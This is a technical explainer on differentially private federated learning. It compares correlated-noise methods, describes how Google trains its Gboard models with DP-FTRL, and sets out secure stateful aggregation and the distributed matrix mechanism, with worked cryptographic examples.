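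The next-word task is the closest to training on phones. It used 100 users per round for 1,600 rounds, and a model trained without noise reached an accuracy of 25.15%. At an ε of about 18, amplified DP-SGD reached about 19% and DP-FTRL reached about 21%. DP-FTRL with 400 users per round was more accurate than amplified DP-SGD with 100 at every ε.

They also calculated how many users per round each method would need to reach a given accuracy. For 23% accuracy, DP-FTRL needed fewer users than amplified DP-SGD when ε was above 8.8. For 24.5%, it needed fewer at every ε up to 50. The calculation assumes that accuracy stays the same when the noise and the number of users grow in proportion, an assumption that earlier experiments support.

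Better correlations have since moved the crossing point. In a CIFAR-10 comparison that Pillutla and colleagues reproduce from work published in 2023, training with correlated noise and no amplification produced more accurate models than amplified DP-SGD when ε was about 3 or higher. Correlated noise can also benefit from random sampling, particularly when the noise is banded, and combining the two gave higher accuracy than DP-SGD at every ε in the comparison. The network was small, with about half a million parameters, and larger networks trained with much larger batches reach considerably higher accuracy at the same ε.

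Correlated noise and amplification help most under different conditions. In a calculation for 2,048 rounds, correlated noise provided most of the benefit at ε = 10, but amplification added a substantial improvement at ε = 1 when batches were small. Neither helps if every batch contains the whole dataset. The potential benefit is large on phones, where a cohort is a small fraction of the population.

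On phones, where amplification is unavailable, distributed training with fresh noise in every round corresponds to DP-SGD without amplification, which was by far the weakest of the three methods in these tests. The comparison is indirect because the server added all the noise in every run. Still, the lack of correlated noise, unlike the lack of random sampling, can explain why distributed training is less accurate than central training on the same phones.

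### Why secure aggregation cannot supply this noise

A trusted server, such as the one that trains Google's keyboard models, can simply store its earlier noise and subtract parts of it later.

In distributed training with 10,000 phones, the total noise of round 1, z₁, is the sum of 10,000 secret shares, and nobody knows it. In round 2, the sum should contain fresh noise minus a fraction λ of z₁, so somebody has to supply the −λz₁ term.

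The server cannot do this because it does not know z₁, and no one can safely tell it. In the example with the true sums 15 and 20, the server saw 21 after the first round. If it later learned that the noise was 6, it could subtract 6 and obtain the exact sum, 15. The noise has to stay secret permanently because the server can store the noisy sum indefinitely.

The phones in round 2 cannot supply the missing part either, because they are mostly different phones and never had the shares from round 1. The phones that drew those shares may be offline or in use. If only 30% of them returned to cancel their shares, at least 70% of the variance of z₁ would remain. Most kinds of correlated noise would also need more than one return. With the best Toeplitz noise, each phone would have to return in every later round to cancel another small part of its share.

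Storing data between rounds instead of noise does not avoid the problem. In the matrix mechanism, the noise Z in CX + Z is independent, so the phones could draw it afresh in each round. But CX mixes the updates of different rounds. In the tree, for example, the node for rounds 1 and 2 is the exact sum of both rounds plus its own fresh noise. Someone would have to hold the exact sum of round 1, which the noise is supposed to protect, until round 2 was finished.

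A smaller memory does not help much either. The method of Kalinin and colleagues reduces the stored noise to the state of a generator, but anyone who has that state can regenerate the noise and remove it. If each of the 10,000 phones uses its own generator, there are 10,000 states to preserve, and the phones that hold them have left. If all phones shared one generator, no phone would need to return, but a single colluding phone, which the operator could buy, could give the server all the noise.

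Ordinary secure aggregation can't keep such a secret between rounds, because its masks and keys serve a single round and the protocol ends once the server has the sum. Correlated noise needs a stateful protocol, in which a secret survives from one round to the next even if every phone that helped create it is gone. Researchers have since proposed two ways to do this. The server can store the secret in encrypted form, or each cohort can pass it to the next in pieces.

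## Google's keyboard models, trained with a trusted server

Since 2022, Google has used DP-FTRL with a trusted server to train the language models in its keyboard, Gboard. The models suggest the next word, complete phrases and rank candidate words while someone types. They run on the phone and have at most about ten million parameters.

### Setting up a training run

The first model predicted the next word for people typing Spanish in Spain. McMahan and Thakurta (2022), in *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees*, report that training took 2,000 rounds over six days, with 6,500 phones per round. The differential privacy guarantee was ρ = 0.81, or ε = 8.9 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. McMahan and Thakurta knew of no earlier announcement of a formal guarantee for a production neural network trained directly on user data.

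Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, turned this into a routine for more than twenty models:

1. Pre-train the model on public web pages. For British English, this saved about 1,000 rounds of private training.
2. Simulate training on public data to find out how much noise the model tolerates.
3. Enlarge the cohort and the noise in proportion until the guarantee is strong enough or the system can't handle more phones.
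4. Set a waiting time that keeps each phone's contributions far apart.
5. Train with DP-FTRL, then calculate the guarantee from the recorded timing of the rounds.

In tests on several keyboard models, cohorts of 500 with noise of 0.54 times the clipping bound produced models about as accurate as cohorts of 6,500 with noise of 7 times the bound. The larger noise makes ρ about 170 times smaller for a phone that contributes on the same schedule. Larger cohorts offset part of this gain, because each phone has to contribute again sooner.

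After a phone contributes to a model, a timer on the phone prevents it from training that model again until the timer runs out. Xu and colleagues set the wait in whole days because the availability of phones follows a daily cycle. But the privacy calculation depends on the number of rounds between a phone's contributions, and training speed varies, so the developers know that number only afterwards.

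For the first Spanish model, a 24-hour wait kept each phone's contributions at least 313 rounds apart. Spain's estimated 4.2 million phones could have filled 647 cohorts before any phone had to contribute again. With a six-day wait, the minimum separation for a later model rose to 526 rounds, and ρ fell to 0.35. A much longer wait could halt training because too few phones would be eligible. A phone that contributes before its wait ends weakens only its own privacy guarantee.

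### The server's noise and secure aggregation

The server draws all the noise and keeps what it needs for later rounds. In Google's software, the server takes the difference between the current round's noise and the previous round's and adds it to each new sum, so it needs the exact sum only briefly and never has to store it.

Google began with tree noise, then adopted banded noise and later BLT noise. For a model with 6.4 million parameters, 400 bands would take up about 10 gigabytes, while the four buffers of BLT noise take up about 0.1 gigabytes.

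Xu and colleagues also trained two of the next-word models, for US English and for Spanish in Spain, with secure aggregation, which hides each phone's update. The server still sees the exact sum and adds the noise itself. In *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023) describe the US English model as combining DP-FTRL with secure aggregation and distributed differential privacy, but Xu and colleagues state that phones do not add noise in their method.

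The US English model's ρ fell from 1.31 in the previous version to 0.25 because the new run had 1,360 rounds instead of 2,800 and a phone could contribute at most twice instead of seven times. Secure aggregation did not cause this improvement. In Spain, the version with secure aggregation had the weaker privacy guarantee, with a ρ of 0.52 instead of 0.35. Secure aggregation made training notably slower but left accuracy almost unchanged, as in the experiments with the distributed discrete Gaussian.

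### Results with real users

*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that Google had launched more than thirty of these models in over 15 countries by February 2024. The models' ε ranged from 0.994 to 13.69 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, and Daly and colleagues also give this range as a ρ of 0.0144 to 1.86.

Xu and colleagues tested new next-word models against the ones already in use. The table shows how the share of suggestions that people picked changed:

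| New model | Model already in use | Change in suggestions picked | ρ of the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Non-neural | +8.28% | 0.48 |
| Portuguese (Portugal) | Non-neural | +3.99% | 1.86 |
| English (US) | Neural, without differential privacy | −0.39% | 1.31 |
| English (US), with secure aggregation | Neural, without differential privacy | −0.30% | 0.25 |
| English (India) | Neural, without differential privacy | +0.19% | 1.14 |
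| Portuguese (Brazil) | Neural, without differential privacy | +0.18% | 0.45 |

The non-neural models were much simpler, so beating them is weak evidence about how much privacy reduces accuracy. The private models did about as well as the neural models they were compared with, which is more informative, but these tests do not isolate the effect of the noise. Zhang and colleagues credit public pre-training and better settings for the nearly unchanged quality of the US English model, and these may have made up for accuracy lost to the noise.

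Google has since extended differential privacy guarantees to all production language models in Gboard that learn from user data, according to *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025). Xu and Zhang also pre-trained models on artificial chat messages written by large language models. Before any private training, this raised next-word accuracy by 22.8% relative to pre-training on web text, but only a slight advantage remained after private training.

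### Why the guarantees differ so much

With ε = 0.994, one person's participation can raise the probability of an outcome to at most 2.7 times what it would be without them, plus δ. With ε = 13.69, the factor is about 880,000. On a fixed training schedule, moving from the weakest guarantee to the strongest would take about 11 times as much noise.

The table compares the model with the weakest guarantee, which used tree noise, to models trained with BLT noise in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024).

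| Model | Estimated phones | Phones per round | Rounds | Minimum separation | Most contributions per phone | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Portugal), tree noise | 0.83 million | 6,500 | 530 | 54 | 8 | 13.69 |
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.83 million | 6,000 | 320 | 49 | 6 | 8.19 |
| Indonesian | 8.9 million | 6,500 | 2,350 | 447 | 5 | 3.93 |
| Spanish (Spain) | 4.2 million | 6,500 | 1,280 | 300 | 4 | 3.46 |
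| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | 6,500 | 2,000 | 2,001 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Portuguese (Brazil), larger cohorts | 16.6 million | 12,000 | 2,000 | 1,181 | 2 | 0.98 |

Population size matters most. Portugal has only enough phones to fill 127 cohorts of 6,500, so the average phone must contribute about four times over 530 rounds. Brazil has enough to fill more than 2,500 cohorts, so training can run for 2,000 rounds without any phone contributing twice.

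The two Brazilian runs show that a larger cohort can more than offset the privacy loss from an extra contribution. The noise rose in proportion to the cohort, by a factor of about 1.85, which on its own would divide ρ by 3.4. Letting phones contribute twice roughly doubled ρ, so overall it fell from 0.022 to 0.014. The two models were about equally accurate, at 13.9% and 14.0%.

The kind of correlated noise also makes a large difference to privacy. For the Indonesian model, McMahan and colleagues compared tree noise with BLT noise over the same number of rounds and with almost the same separation. Accuracy was 5.8% with tree noise and 5.9% with BLT noise, but BLT noise lowered ρ from 0.94 to 0.20.

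Each of these guarantees covers a single training run and excludes the privacy loss from tuning the settings. A phone in Spain could contribute both to the next-word model, with a ρ of 0.35, and to a model for ranking candidate words, with a ρ of 0.89. In the worst case, its total ρ across the two models would be 1.24.

### Who is protected from whom

The guarantee covers the finished model and the model after each round, but not what the server handles before it adds the noise.

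| Possible attacker | What they could see | What protects the phone's owner |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with the finished model | The finished model | Differential privacy |
| Authorised Google engineers, and owners of phones in later rounds | The model after each round | Differential privacy |
| Someone in control of the server, without secure aggregation | Each phone's update, the exact sums and the noise | Google's access controls |
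| Someone in control of the server, with secure aggregation | The exact sums and the noise | Cryptography for single updates, access controls for the sums |

Zhang and colleagues explain that a team separate from Gboard runs the training service, which doesn't log individual updates or give anyone access to them. Google also reviews the code and requires several people to approve sensitive actions. It prioritized a formal privacy guarantee for the models because far more people can examine a released model than can access the server.

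People also have to trust the server to add the noise. A phone's owner can't check this, and a model trained with too little noise would work just as well on the phone. The server has to keep its stored noise as secret as the updates.

### Better-spaced contributions

Even with a trusted server, training on phones loses some privacy because the server has to take whichever phones are available. In one training run for Japanese, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but never finished it.

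These figures come from a September 2026 paper by Daly and colleagues comparing the old system with a new one that trains in secure hardware. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes how Google had already used such hardware to find new words for Gboard. In the new system, phones upload encrypted data before training begins, so the training program can use each upload equally often and at the widest possible intervals.

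For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, the minimum separation rose from 561 rounds to 1,822, and the maximum number of contributions from one phone fell from eight to three. The new system needed noise of 5.16 times the clipping bound to reach ρ = 0.232, while the old system would have needed 9.54 times. In a live test, an English model from the new system had a ρ of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model in use. People typed equally fast and corrected about as many words with either model. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

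Both systems add correlated noise centrally, and neither gains privacy from secret sampling. So controlling when each phone's data enters training can nearly halve the noise needed, though it is not one of the two techniques Daly and colleagues named in 2024.

### The contrast with text selection

Google also trained Android's text selection model on phones, but its ε was in the hundreds. If ε was 200, ρ was around 100, more than 50 times that of the keyboard model with the weakest guarantee. However, this very weak guarantee holds against an honest-but-curious server, while the keyboard models' much stronger guarantees offer no protection from the server.

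Correlated noise is the more likely cause, since neither system could sample phones at random. The history of the Spanish keyboard model supports this. In 2020, Google trained that model with independent noise in every round, and it had no meaningful formal privacy guarantee. McMahan and Thakurta report that the 2022 model, trained with correlated noise, had both a meaningful guarantee and better quality. Both versions had the same task and had noise added by the server, though other settings may have changed.

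In a rough calculation for Brazil, with 2,000 rounds and each phone contributing once, the best correlated (Toeplitz) noise has about 160 times less variance in the worst running sum than independent noise with the same ρ. Matching that variance with independent noise would raise ρ from 0.022 to about 3.6 and ε from 1.25 to about 22. The strong guarantee would become a weak one, but ε would still be far below the hundreds. For a model that started with Portugal's ρ of 1.86, a 50-fold increase in ρ could push ε into the hundreds.

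The Android figure may therefore also reflect a smaller population, smaller cohorts or more frequent contributions, none of which Hartmann and Kairouz disclose. Text selection is also a different task, and its model may tolerate less noise than the keyboard models. Distributed noise might also achieve a lower ε, since Hartmann and Kairouz planned to use more noise in future.

A more controlled test would train one keyboard model twice, with the same cohorts and schedule, and change only the noise. This test would require a way for phones to produce correlated noise together. In February 2024, Xu and Zhang wrote that Google was working to extend DP-FTRL to distributed privacy, but in July 2025 they still described the production system as using central privacy with a trusted server.

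## Secure stateful aggregation, which keeps the memory encrypted

In October 2024, the same month that Daly and colleagues named statefulness as an obstacle, *Secure Stateful Aggregation* (Ball, Bell-Clark and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way around it. The server stores sums from earlier rounds in encrypted form and can't read them. The phones hold pieces of the key, which each cohort passes on to the next. Together, the phones in a cohort can help the server decrypt one chosen combination of the stored sums, such as new updates plus fresh noise minus old noise, without decrypting any of its parts separately. Correlated noise needs a secret that lasts after the phones that created it have left, but because the key is passed on, no phone has to come back later.

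### Store and Reveal

The protocol maintains a list that can only grow. Each step adds one entry:

entry i = sum of the clients' inputs in step i + λ₁ · entry 1 + … + λᵢ₋₁ · entry i−1.

The weights λ are public whole numbers, and many of them are zero. In a Store step, the new entry stays encrypted. In a Reveal step, the server learns the value of the new entry and nothing else.

With tree noise, each round of training takes two steps. First, the phones Store fresh noise, with each phone contributing a small share. Then they Reveal the sum of their updates plus a combination of the stored noises. Suppose the true sums of four rounds are 15, 20, 10 and 5, and the noises are z₁ = 6, z₂ = −2, z₃ = 3 and z₄ = −1.

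| Round | What the server learns | Its running sum | True running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 + z₁ = 21 | 21 | 15 |
| 2 | 20 + z₂ − z₁ = 12 | 33 | 35 |
| 3 | 10 + z₃ = 13 | 46 | 45 |
| 4 | 5 + z₄ − z₃ − z₂ = 3 | 49 | 50 |

After round 4, the only noise left in the running sum is z₄, so its error is −1. Without the subtractions, the same four draws would have left an error of 6. Neither the phones in round 4 nor the server has access to the values of z₂ or z₃.

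For banded noise, Ball and colleagues reverse the roles and Store the updates instead of the noise. The server then holds the exact sum of every round, which would be unacceptable if it could read them. Take the earlier example in which the server subtracts half of the first noise in the second round. The matrix C has the rows (1, 0) and (½, 1), which double to the whole numbers (2, 0) and (1, 2). With true sums of 15 and 20 and noises of 12 and −4, doubled to match, the server learns

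- 2 × 15 + 12 = 42,
- 15 + 2 × 20 − 4 = 51.

The server halves 42 to get 21, then computes (51 − 21)/2 = 15. This last calculation uses numbers that are already private, so it needs no encryption. A trusted server that stored its noise would have released the same values, 21 and 15.

### Encrypting a sum that nobody knows

A ciphertext in this protocol has the form

c = As + Te + x,

where x is the secret value, s is the key, A is public and random, e is a small random error, and T is a fixed number larger than any value x can take. All arithmetic is modulo a large number q. Someone who knows s can subtract As, which leaves Te + x. Dividing this by T leaves the remainder x.

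Without the error, anyone who knew or guessed some of the values x could solve for s with basic algebra. In practice, s is a list of thousands of numbers and A is a matrix, so each ciphertext amounts to a large system of equations with small unknown errors. Finding s from such equations is the learning with errors problem. Ball and colleagues use its ring version, Ring-LWE, in which A has a regular structure that makes it compact and fast to multiply.

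If two clients encrypt x₁ and x₂ using the same A but different keys s₁ and s₂, the sum of their ciphertexts is an encryption of x₁ + x₂ under the key s₁ + s₂. In an example with single numbers, q = 10,007, T = 100, A = 4,321, and three clients hold the values 5, 2 and 8.

| Value | Key share | A × key share, modulo q | Error | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 3,182 | 1 | 3,182 + 100 + 5 = 3,287 |
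| 2 | 20 | 6,364 | −1 | 6,364 − 100 + 2 = 6,266 |
| 8 | 27 | 6,590 | 3 | 6,590 + 300 + 8 = 6,898 |

The messages add up to 6,444 modulo q, which is an encryption of 15 under the key 57. The key is the sum of the three shares. Each client in the first cohort draws its own share at random, so no one knows the whole key.

### Passing the key on

Before these clients leave, each splits its share into random pieces and sends them, encrypted, to randomly chosen clients in the next cohort. The client whose share is 10 might send 3,900 to one client and 6,117 to another, which add up to 10 modulo 10,007. Each new client adds the pieces it receives. The new shares might be 9,000, 4,110 and 6,961, which look nothing like the old ones but still add up to 57 modulo 10,007.

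A client's share stays secret as long as at least one of its pieces goes to an honest client. Sending pieces to more recipients lowers the chance that all of them are colluders. By the paper's formula, with 1,000 cohorts of 1,000 clients and 10% colluders, 32 recipients per client are enough to keep the chance of any failure in the whole run below one in a million.

### Why decryption needs noise of its own

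To decrypt the stored sum, each new client could multiply its share by A and send the result. The three results, 1,798, 6,892 and 7,446, add up to 6,129 modulo q. The server would subtract this from 6,444 to get 315, and dividing by 100 would leave a remainder of 15.

But this would also reveal the key. The equation 4,321 · s = 6,129 modulo 10,007 has only one solution, s = 57, and the server could use it to decrypt everything it had stored. To prevent this, each client adds a small random multiple of T to its message. If the clients add −200, +100 and −100, the total falls to 5,929, and the server gets 6,444 − 5,929 = 515, which still leaves a remainder of 15. The server can calculate that the errors add up to 5, but not how much of this came from the original encryption, so it can't work out 6,129.

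These errors are unrelated to differential privacy. They disappear when the server takes the remainder, so they don't reduce accuracy. They must be larger for longer training runs, because every opening gives the server another hint about the original errors. For 1,000 rounds, the paper's formula sets their standard deviation at about 202, compared with the 3.2 common for a single encryption.

The server can also multiply a stored ciphertext by a weight before adding it to others. Each entry has its own A, so the clients' messages can decrypt only the combination for which the clients computed them. For example, messages that decrypt z₄ − z₃ − z₂ plus the new updates can't be used to decrypt z₂ alone.

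### When a phone drops out

In secure stateful aggregation, a phone that drops out at the wrong moment could spoil the whole training run, rather than one sum as in ordinary secure aggregation. If the client holding the share 4,110 disappears before passing it on, nobody can decrypt any stored entry again.

Ball and colleagues therefore give each client a group of chaperones, chosen at random from later cohorts. Whoever sends the client a piece of the key also splits that piece into backup shares for chaperones in the cohort after the client's. If the client drops out, enough chaperones working together can rebuild the pieces, which the server adds up to get 4,110. From then on, the server uses this number itself. The rest of the key stays secret because the server doesn't know the other two shares.

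If the client had already sent its encrypted update, the server could use the rebuilt share to decrypt it. To prevent this, the client adds a second mask, as in Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol, and gives backup shares of the mask's seed to chaperones in the next cohort. The chaperones help rebuild either the key share or the seed, but never both.

The formal proof covers only the version without dropouts. Ball and colleagues give an informal argument for the chaperones, assuming that few enough of them are corrupt.

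### How much data each phone sends

Ball and colleagues calculated message sizes for 1,000 rounds, with 16-bit values and settings that should withstand about 2¹²⁸ steps of attack.

| Length of the vector | Clients per cohort | Data sent by each client | Compared with unencrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 16.76 KB | 8.38 times |
| 1,000 | 10 million | 40.77 KB | 20.38 times |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 449 KB | 2.25 times |
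| 10 million | 1,000 | 34.88 MB | 1.74 times |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 43.87 MB | 2.19 times |

The largest Gboard models have about ten million parameters, so the 74% overhead at that size is the most relevant figure. Short vectors have much higher overhead because of the key. The sizes in the table match one encrypted vector plus one value as long as the key. With 1,000 parameters and 1,000 clients, the vector is 5.5 KB and the key is 11.3 KB. With ten million parameters, the key is less than 1 MB of the total. Long vectors also allow packing, in which one large encrypted number holds up to 16 parameters.

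The key-sized value comes from a shortcut in which clients send each other short seeds that expand into random pieces, and send the server a single correction that makes the total correct. Sending 32 full-length pieces of a 0.9 MB key would take about 28 MB, almost as much as the update itself.

These figures probably understate the upload for a training round, because they seem to include only one encrypted vector, and each round needs one for Store and another for Reveal. Ball and colleagues expect the same phones to do both, so each phone would upload about 69 MB, or 3.4 times the unencrypted size.

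The table also leaves out messages between clients, which Ball and colleagues call much smaller. They estimate roughly κ² messages of κ bits each for κ-bit security. At κ = 128, these total about 0.26 MB, which is negligible next to 34.88 MB but several times larger than the uploads for short vectors.

Ball and colleagues report no running times. Bienstock, Kumar and Polychroniadou, who developed a competing protocol based on secret sharing, expect this one to send less data but compute more slowly (*DMM*, 2025). They measured neither difference, because Ball and colleagues published no code.

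### Which kinds of noise it can produce

The encryption works with whole numbers, so the entries of C must be whole numbers after scaling. Ball and colleagues propose finding the best matrix in the usual way and then rounding it, which they expect to reduce accuracy only slightly. The matrix must also be banded, so that each new release uses only a limited number of stored sums. With 400 bands and ten million parameters, the server would keep about 14 GB of ciphertexts, which a data centre can easily store.

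BLT noise, which Google adopted for its keyboard models after banded noise, doesn't fit this method. Ball and colleagues say only that it combines badly with rounding to whole numbers. This is probably because BLT multiplies a buffer by a factor such as 0.9 in every round. Exact whole-number arithmetic would have to multiply by 9 each time and leave the division by 10 for later, so after 100 rounds the numbers would have about 100 extra digits.

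### A server that chooses the cohorts

The proof assumes an honest-but-curious server and a limit on the fraction of corrupt clients in every cohort. Clients also need a trustworthy directory of public keys. Otherwise, the server could invent the next cohort and receive all the pieces of the key itself.

A cohort needs the keys of the next two cohorts because it sends key pieces to one and backup shares to the other. At the pace of Google's first Spanish keyboard model, the server would have to choose phones about nine minutes ahead, and some of them will be unplugged from their chargers before their turn.

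A cohort made up entirely of colluders would do far more damage here than in ordinary secure aggregation, where it would expose nothing because it contains no honest client's data. With secure stateful aggregation, the cohort would hold the whole key and could decrypt every stored entry, including the exact sums of earlier rounds if the noise is banded.

A dishonest server may be able to learn the noise without the key. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) points out that the server could run the same round twice with different cohorts. In the tree example, round 2 reveals 20 + z₂ − z₁. If the server repeats the round with fake clients that contribute only noise it knows, it learns z₁ = 6. It can then subtract 6 from the 21 it saw in round 1 to get the exact sum, 15. Honest clients can't tell that the round has happened before, because they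 were not in the other cohort.

Ball and colleagues are inconsistent about such attacks. In one place they write that the protocol is secure against a malicious server by default, because the server sends no messages of its own. Elsewhere they say, more accurately, that they only suspect this, and that an honest choice of participants is a very big assumption if the server is malicious.

Takagi and Hasegawa propose running the aggregation inside a protected part of the server's processor. A dishonest operator could restart that hardware from an old saved state, so in each round a random group of clients checks that the state is the latest one. They calculate that a forged state has about a one in 100 million chance of passing. The check prevents the operator from repeating rounds, but the design relies on trust in the hardware instead of encryption under a shared key.

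*Distributed HDMM* (2025) combines a form of the matrix mechanism with secure aggregation and protects clients from a malicious server if most clients are honest. It answers sets of statistical queries rather than training models, so it doesn't solve the problem of keeping noise secret over thousands of rounds.

### A new attack on the underlying problem

The encryption's security depends on Ring-LWE being hard to solve. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some versions of the problem, with a running time that grows much more slowly with the size of the ring than cryptographers had thought possible. Aaronson (2026) concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* that, in theory, Ring-LWE can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers.

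The algorithm is far too slow to use in practice. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the US standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Anthropic found no faster way to attack mainstream systems with ordinary computers.

These estimates don't apply directly to secure stateful aggregation, because the algorithm's advantage grows with the degree of the ring. The standards use degrees from 256 to 1,024 (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*), while the settings in Ball and colleagues' benchmarks range from 2,048 to 16,384. The higher degrees don't make these settings breakable today, but CIRG expect the attack to improve, and an operator can keep the ciphertexts for decades. Anyone who found the key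 could decrypt all the stored entries at once.

### An accuracy gain without a trained model

Ball and colleagues infer the gain in accuracy from experiments in which a trusted server added correlated noise, such as those by Kairouz and McMahan's group on DP-FTRL. They did not train any models themselves.

The inference is strong because the server ends up with the same noisy sums that a trusted server would have computed, apart from rounding and a little extra noise. The usual allowance for 10% corrupt clients increases the variance by 11%. The paper's formula doesn't account for the noise lost when clients drop out. Allowing for 20% dropouts as well would bring the increase to 43% when no clients drop out.

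Dropouts don't disturb the cancellation, though, because the server subtracts the stored entry itself. Later rounds remove exactly the noise that reached the list, however many phones left before contributing. Even with 43% more variance, the best Toeplitz noise would leave at most about 15σ² in any running sum over 1,024 rounds, compared with 1,024σ² for independent noise.

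## The distributed matrix mechanism, and the accuracy gap it measures

Bienstock and colleagues at J.P. Morgan tested their protocol, the distributed matrix mechanism, by training models, which Ball and colleagues did not do. The mechanism, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2025, also keeps old noise secret from the server while phones join and leave. The phones in each round pass the noise to the phones in the next, in pieces that reveal nothing on their own, rather than leaving it encrypted on the server.

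### Splitting a number into shares

The pieces come from secret sharing, a method Adi Shamir published in 1979. To hide a number, a client draws a random line starting at that number, then hands out points on the line.

Suppose the number is 6 and everyone calculates modulo 101, which is prime so that division also works. If the line rises by 40 per step, its height is 46 after one step, 86 after two, and 126, which wraps around to 25, after three. Clients A, B and C receive these three heights as their shares. Any two of them can recover the number. A and B, for instance, calculate 2 × 46 − 86 = 6. A alone learns nothing about the number, because for every possible starting number, exactly one slope would have given A the share 46.

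Shares can also be added. If a second client shares the number −2 with a slope of 17, A, B and C receive 15, 32 and 49. A adds its two shares to get 61, and B gets 118, which is 17 modulo 101. Together they can recover 2 × 61 − 17 = 105, which is 4 modulo 101, the sum of 6 and −2. A cohort can therefore hold shares of its total noise even though each client drew only a small part of it and nobody knows the total.

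In larger cohorts, clients use curves with more bends instead of lines. The more bends a curve has, the more shares it takes to reconstruct the secret.

### Handing the noise to the next cohort

Suppose clients A, B and C hold shares of the first round's total noise, z₁ = 6, and clients D, E and F take over in the second round. If A simply gave its share to D, and B gave its share to E, an attacker who controlled A in the first round and E in the second would have two points on the same line and could calculate the noise.

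Each departing client instead treats its share as a new secret and splits it with a fresh random line. If C has dropped out, A splits 46 with a slope of 10, and B splits 86 with a slope of 30. Since the noise equals twice A's share minus B's, each new client doubles the piece from A and subtracts the piece from B, which gives it a share of the same noise on a new line.

In the earlier example with tree noise, the server should obtain 20 + z₂ − z₁ in the second round, where 20 is the true sum and z₂ = −2 is the fresh noise. The new cohort shares its updates and fresh noise in the same way, so D, E and F also hold shares of 20 − 2 = 18.

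| Modulo 101 | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece of A's share | 56 | 66 | 76 |
| Piece of B's share | 15 | 45 | 75 |
| New share of z₁ | 97 | 87 | 77 |
| Share of 18 | 23 | 28 | 33 |
| Difference, sent to the server | 27 | 42 | 57 |

The server calculates 2 × 27 − 42 = 12, which is 20 − 2 − 6. Neither the server nor any single client ever learns z₁.

After sending their results to the server, D, E and F split their shares again for the third cohort, and each cohort does the same for the next until the noise is no longer needed. The clients pass on only noise, because the server needs each round's updates just once. In real training, each client first clips, rotates and rounds its update as in the distributed discrete Gaussian mechanism. All messages between clients are encrypted and travel through the server.

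### From 4,096 numbers to nine

This handover requires far too much communication for a large model. Every client in a cohort of n sends a piece to each of the n clients in the next cohort, so passing on a single value means sending n² numbers. With 64 clients in each cohort, that is 4,096 numbers for one parameter of one noise vector.

Bienstock and colleagues reduce the overhead with packed secret sharing, which hides several secrets in one curve. For example, the curve 16 + 11x + x² hides the secrets 6 and −2, which are its values at x = −1 and x = −2. Four clients receive its values at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are 28, 42, 58 and 76. Any three of them can work out the curve and recover both secrets, while one client alone learns nothing about either. Each client now stores one number for two secrets, but recovering them takes three clients instead of two.

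The handover uses packing twice. Suppose each curve holds k secrets and the cohort has k such curves, so the secrets form a k-by-k table with one curve per row. Each client holds one number per row. It packs these k numbers into a single new curve and sends one point on it to each client in the next cohort. The clients still send n² numbers in total, but they now transfer k² secrets. If k is a third of n, they send nine numbers per secret, however large the cohort is. The new clients can combine what they receive into packed shares of the same table with its rows and columns swapped.

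Nine numbers per secret are spread over all n clients, so each client sends less when the cohort is larger.

Packing more tightly would reduce communication further, but the protocol would tolerate fewer clients colluding or dropping out. At k = n/3, these clients must together make up less than a third of the cohort. Lowering that limit to a quarter would reduce communication from nine numbers to four, while raising it to five twelfths would increase it to 36.

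### The accuracy experiments

Bienstock and colleagues trained models to predict the next word in Stack Overflow text and to recognise handwritten characters from Federated EMNIST, two of the public datasets that Kairouz and colleagues had used for the distributed discrete Gaussian mechanism. They used 40 clients per round and protected everything each person contributed. They tried two kinds of correlated noise, a refined version of tree noise that makes better use of the noisy nodes and noise from a numerically optimised matrix.

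| Task and noise | People in the data | Rounds | Minimum separation | Most contributions per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word, optimised matrix | 342,477 | 2,052 | 342 | 6 |
| Next word, tree | 342,477 | 2,048 | 512 | 4 |
| Characters, optimised matrix | 3,400 | 1,445 | 85 | 17 |
| Characters, tree | 3,400 | 1,024 | 64 | 16 |

At the same ε, the distributed matrix mechanism was 5 to 6 percentage points more accurate than the distributed discrete Gaussian on next-word prediction, and about 4 points more accurate on handwritten characters. The advantage held across the tested values of ε. Tree noise was only slightly less accurate than the optimised matrix.

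For next-word prediction, Bienstock and colleagues also trained models with a trusted server that added correlated noise. The distributed models were nearly as accurate as these, and sometimes more accurate. In the paper, they attribute the remaining difference to rounding, values that wrap around, and the fact that sums of discrete Gaussian draws are not exactly discrete Gaussian. Their summary for the conference makes a stronger claim, "the same utility" as central privacy. They report no comparison with a trusted server for handwritten characters.

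A gain of 5 to 6 points is large for this task, because a next-word model trained without noise in the earlier DP-FTRL experiments reached only about 25% accuracy.

The paper uses discrete Gaussian noise throughout. Skellam noise performed much worse in preliminary tests, although Agarwal and colleagues had found no real difference between the two. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

### Why this is the most direct measurement

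Most of the evidence about correlated noise comes from experiments in which a trusted server added it. Those experiments show how much correlating the noise improves accuracy, but not whether the improvement is as large when phones have to produce the noise together, with rounding and modular arithmetic. Comparisons between real products, such as Google's keyboard and text selection models, can't isolate this effect because the task, the population and the amount of noise all differ.

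Both distributed methods train on the same task and data with an untrusted server, round updates in the same way, and draw the same type of noise. The main difference is that in the distributed matrix mechanism, later rounds cancel part of the earlier noise. On Stack Overflow, this brought accuracy close to that of central training. If secure aggregation or rounding had caused much of the gap, a large gap would have remained.

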